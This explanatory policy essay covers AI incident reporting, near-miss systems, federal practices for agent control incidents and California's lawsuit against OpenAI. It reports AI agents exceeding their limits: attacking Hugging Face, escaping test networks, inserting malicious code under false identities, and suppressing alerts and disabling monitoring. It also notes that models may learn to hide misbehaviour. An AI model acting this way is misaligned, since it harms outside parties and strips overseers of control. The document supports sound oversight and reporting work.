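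An organization can search for an intruder only in the logs it still has. The Philadelphia police and Services Australia each waited more than 80 days to hear what an agent had done, so a victim that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had nothing to check. Keeping logs for 90 days would have been just enough in both cases. It would not have been enough for a breach by Google's Gemini in May 2026, which Google took about four months to confirm, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga.

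The developer has to save its own records even sooner. An AI system may respond differently to similar conditions, so staff may not be able to reproduce an incident afterwards. Participants raised this problem at a May 2026 workshop held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A reporting deadline alone doesn't solve the problem, because a developer can report on time and still delete the transcripts.

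To prevent a repeat, someone has to question the developer's fix before the system restarts. A 72-hour report on the takeover of OpenAI's software store could have arrived on the day the agents reached the internet again. A rule against restarting until an outsider had checked the containment would have helped more here than a shorter deadline.

A reporting delay of a few days matters less when investigators are looking for an incident's cause. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency that would investigate significant AI incidents and recommend safety measures. It could examine disagreements such as the one over why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could respond by hiding the test solutions better if the agents wanted them, but that would not remove the motive if the agents wanted to learn how the scoring worked, as METR concluded.

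People can spot patterns only by comparing reports from several companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorized actions during training or evaluation between July and October 2026, and about half affected an outside party, according to TechRadar. Developers can already exchange some information privately. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among companies including those four to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, but says it is unclear how they use the agreement. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argues that the UK government should learn of new AI harms through incident reports rather than from the news.

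Changing the rules takes longest. Australia's government has accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review that followed the Medicare incident, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. One recommendation is to consider a legal deadline for reporting AI security incidents, and the government also plans a new AI safety regulator. OpenAI's late notice didn't prevent these steps and probably strengthened the case for a deadline. In the United States, NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a possible new part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, which can cause harm even when nobody has attacked the system.

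### Near misses

A near miss can have the same cause as an accident without hurting anyone. Near misses also tend to be more common, so investigators who collect them can see a pattern without waiting for several disasters. According to Hoefer, near misses can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, rather than the single failure an accident reveals.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that its agents had taken unauthorized actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The tests allowed internet access and had some safeguards switched off, so the 8% is not a failure rate for ordinary products. One agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.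 A report could still warn other projects, whose maintainers might otherwise accept similar code.

A 1974 airliner crash in the United States shows the danger of keeping such a report inside one company. That autumn, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an air traffic clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. Once the danger had passed, the crew told the airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, on 1 December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach. The aircraft hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

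The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then clarified the rules on how low a pilot may fly after such a clearance. In 1975 it set up a national reporting system for near misses. Pilots were wary of reporting to an agency that could punish them, so NASA, which has no power over their licences, began collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes identifying details, publishes many of the reports and sends alerts about hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though not for an accident or a crime. The ten days start when the pilot knew or should have known of the violation, which is a stricter trigger than California or New York uses for AI incident reports.

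*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, and that the Basel II banking rules treat near-miss data as part of managing risk. Most official definitions of an AI incident, including those of the OECD and the EU's AI Act, instead require actual harm, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

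*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends extending reporting rules to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports, according to Hoefer. Without an incentive to be candid, a duty to report near misses might produce few useful reports, because often only the developer knows that one occurred and officials would struggle to catch a company that kept quiet. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests protecting companies that disclose near misses from some liability, or having regulators give them credit for good faith.

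The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, prefers voluntary channels for near misses and other minor events. It argues that an overly broad duty to report could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. This is a real risk if the law requires companies to report every odd log entry. But a voluntary system lets each company decide what everyone else learns. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose its agents' takeover of a German wiki because it did not consider the episode a security incident. A duty to report only when an agent leaves its test environment or disables its monitoring would cover some of the most informative near misses.

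### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating advanced AI agents. The practices are voluntary, so a developer doesn't break the law merely by ignoring them. The document is expressly not legal or compliance guidance, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

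A "control incident", in brief, is significant uninstructed action by agents that compromises their operator's controls. A "control near-miss" is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign would normally fall outside the definition too, because people directed it.

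Neither federal definition requires actual harm. The attempt to insert malicious code into the open-source project would probably be a control incident, but under California's law it would be at most a near miss. If an agent found an unsecured route out of its test network and staff closed the route before the agent used it, that would be a control near-miss.

The practices ask developers to keep far more than the state reporting forms do. After an incident, a developer should preserve these items to the extent that investigators need them:

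- the model's weights and its intermediate checkpoints (saved versions from training)
- the test environment and its network logs
- time-stamped records of the agent's actions and reasoning, protected against tampering
- actions that the agent attempted but the system rejected

The rejected actions are especially useful for studying near misses, because they show what an agent would have done with weaker controls.

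Hoefer writes that the guidance also calls for root-cause analysis and an after-action report, a written review of the incident and the response to it. People should verify the key facts, and models from outside the original model's family should cross-check them. Staff should also look for similar agents that were involved or had the same control failure. Before restarting, the developer should test whether its new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's actions. If OpenAI had done this properly in early July, it might have found that it had closed only one of the routes to the internet.

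If the incident happened during training, the developer must also be careful about what the model learns from the response. A model that receives lower scores only when staff catch it misbehaving may learn to hide the behaviour. The agencies therefore recommend recovery methods that neither reinforce the harmful behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even those who were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. Developers should meet their legal reporting duties first and then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. Finally, they should publish details, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

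The TechRadar piece objects that the document advises developers but not their potential victims, such as Services Australia, which was not training or testing an agent. That is a fair criticism of its scope. A victim's own logs are also valuable because the agent did not write them.

Although the practices are voluntary, developers may come under legal pressure to follow them. National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. In a lawsuit, a company that deleted its logs might have to explain why it ignored the government's advice.

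### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit's two claims are that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that it created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

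California says OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", more than the company had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the number came from OpenAI and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office nevertheless described the attack on Hugging Face as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". Without details of the other cases, the public can't tell how many were break-ins and how many were minor test failures.

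In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, and would continue to share information with the Attorney General's office.

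Other developers have disclosed similar failures, which may help OpenAI argue that the problem is hard to prevent. Those disclosures don't address the separate allegation that OpenAI misled people about its precautions. No court has ruled on either claim.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of that size. A court could count violations differently, and the other orders could cost OpenAI much more.

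California sued OpenAI 118 days after the company disclosed its role in the attack. A report a few days earlier in July would have made little difference to the suit, since the state had time to investigate and issue subpoenas. The contents of the records matter more. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. An incident report with little more than a date and a short statement would not have supplied the missing information.

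### Candour and liability

Bonta cited two of OpenAI's own publications in California's lawsuit against the company, the Associated Press reports. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research that found more capable models harder to supervise. Both publications could help other developers check their own monitoring, but a lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude from the lawsuit that it is safer to publish less.

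But saying little didn't protect OpenAI either. The state could demand information the company hadn't volunteered, and it made the company's alleged lack of transparency part of its case. A company that hides a failure also risks repeating it, and a second incident may be harder to defend in court.

Companies can also investigate candidly and keep the results private. National Law Review advises them to have lawyers direct incident investigations where appropriate, so they can claim legal privilege, a right to keep certain communications with lawyers out of court. Privilege may encourage engineers to speak freely, but it may also keep the analysis of the cause, the most useful part for other developers, inside the company.

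EU Regulation 376/2014 requires certain aviation events to be reported and protects those who report them through the removal of identifying details and non-punitive treatment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach for reports under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act.

The comparison with aviation has limits. American pilots who report to NASA are protecting their own licences, while an AI developer may have profited from taking the risk that led to the incident. If reporting gave the developer immunity, the people harmed could lose their compensation.

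Protecting only near-miss reports would avoid much of this problem, because a near miss has no victim to compensate. But plaintiffs in later cases could not use those reports as evidence. In *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, Lecher reports that Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", and earlier near misses are the kind of evidence that shows a company could have foreseen an accident. A law could protect near-miss reports the way CIRCIA protects reports of cyber incidents, so that plaintiffs could still use the company's other records to prove that it had been warned. Losing the reports as evidence seems acceptable if protecting them leads companies to write near-miss reports they would otherwise never write.

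### Whether confidential reports teach anyone

Because California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, one objection is that the reports teach nobody.

Officials can learn from incident reports even if the reports are never published. California's officials can share them with legislators and other parts of government, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, according to the text in Counsel Stack. Legislators could use the reports to change the definition of an incident, for example.

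The objection is much stronger for other developers and potential victims, whom the statute does not name as recipients. NASA's aviation system keeps reporters' identities confidential but still publishes what happened and warns people who face the same hazard. California's office could similarly describe a weakness without naming the company that reported it. The statute's reporting section neither provides for nor expressly forbids such alerts.

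California's anonymized annual summary, due from 1 January 2027, will be too slow to help anyone fix a weakness that attackers are already using. Each summary covers only incidents that the office has reviewed since the last one, so an incident reviewed in January 2027 might not appear until 2028. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, which may include technical details that other developers need.

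Anonymity is difficult when there are few frontier developers. A summary that mentioned hundreds of agents attacking a company that hosts AI models would identify OpenAI. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends different levels of detail for the public, for researchers trying to reproduce an incident, and for courts. It also recommends replacing narrative descriptions with categories broad enough to contain a sufficient number of reports. However, if California receives only three reports in a year, even a broad category may contain just one.

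The first summary may also contain few incidents, if any, since officials decided that even the attack on Hugging Face was not reportable. A count of zero would not show whether developers are complying with the law.

Even a reliable incident count would be little help in judging whether AI was becoming safer. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that officials can't interpret the count without knowing how many opportunities there were for an incident. With self-driving cars, they can divide crashes by miles driven. If California counted four incidents one year and eight the next while the number of agent runs tripled, the rate per run would have fallen by a third even though the count had doubled. The four items on California's reporting form don't include the number of runs, so the office would have to get that figure from developers separately.
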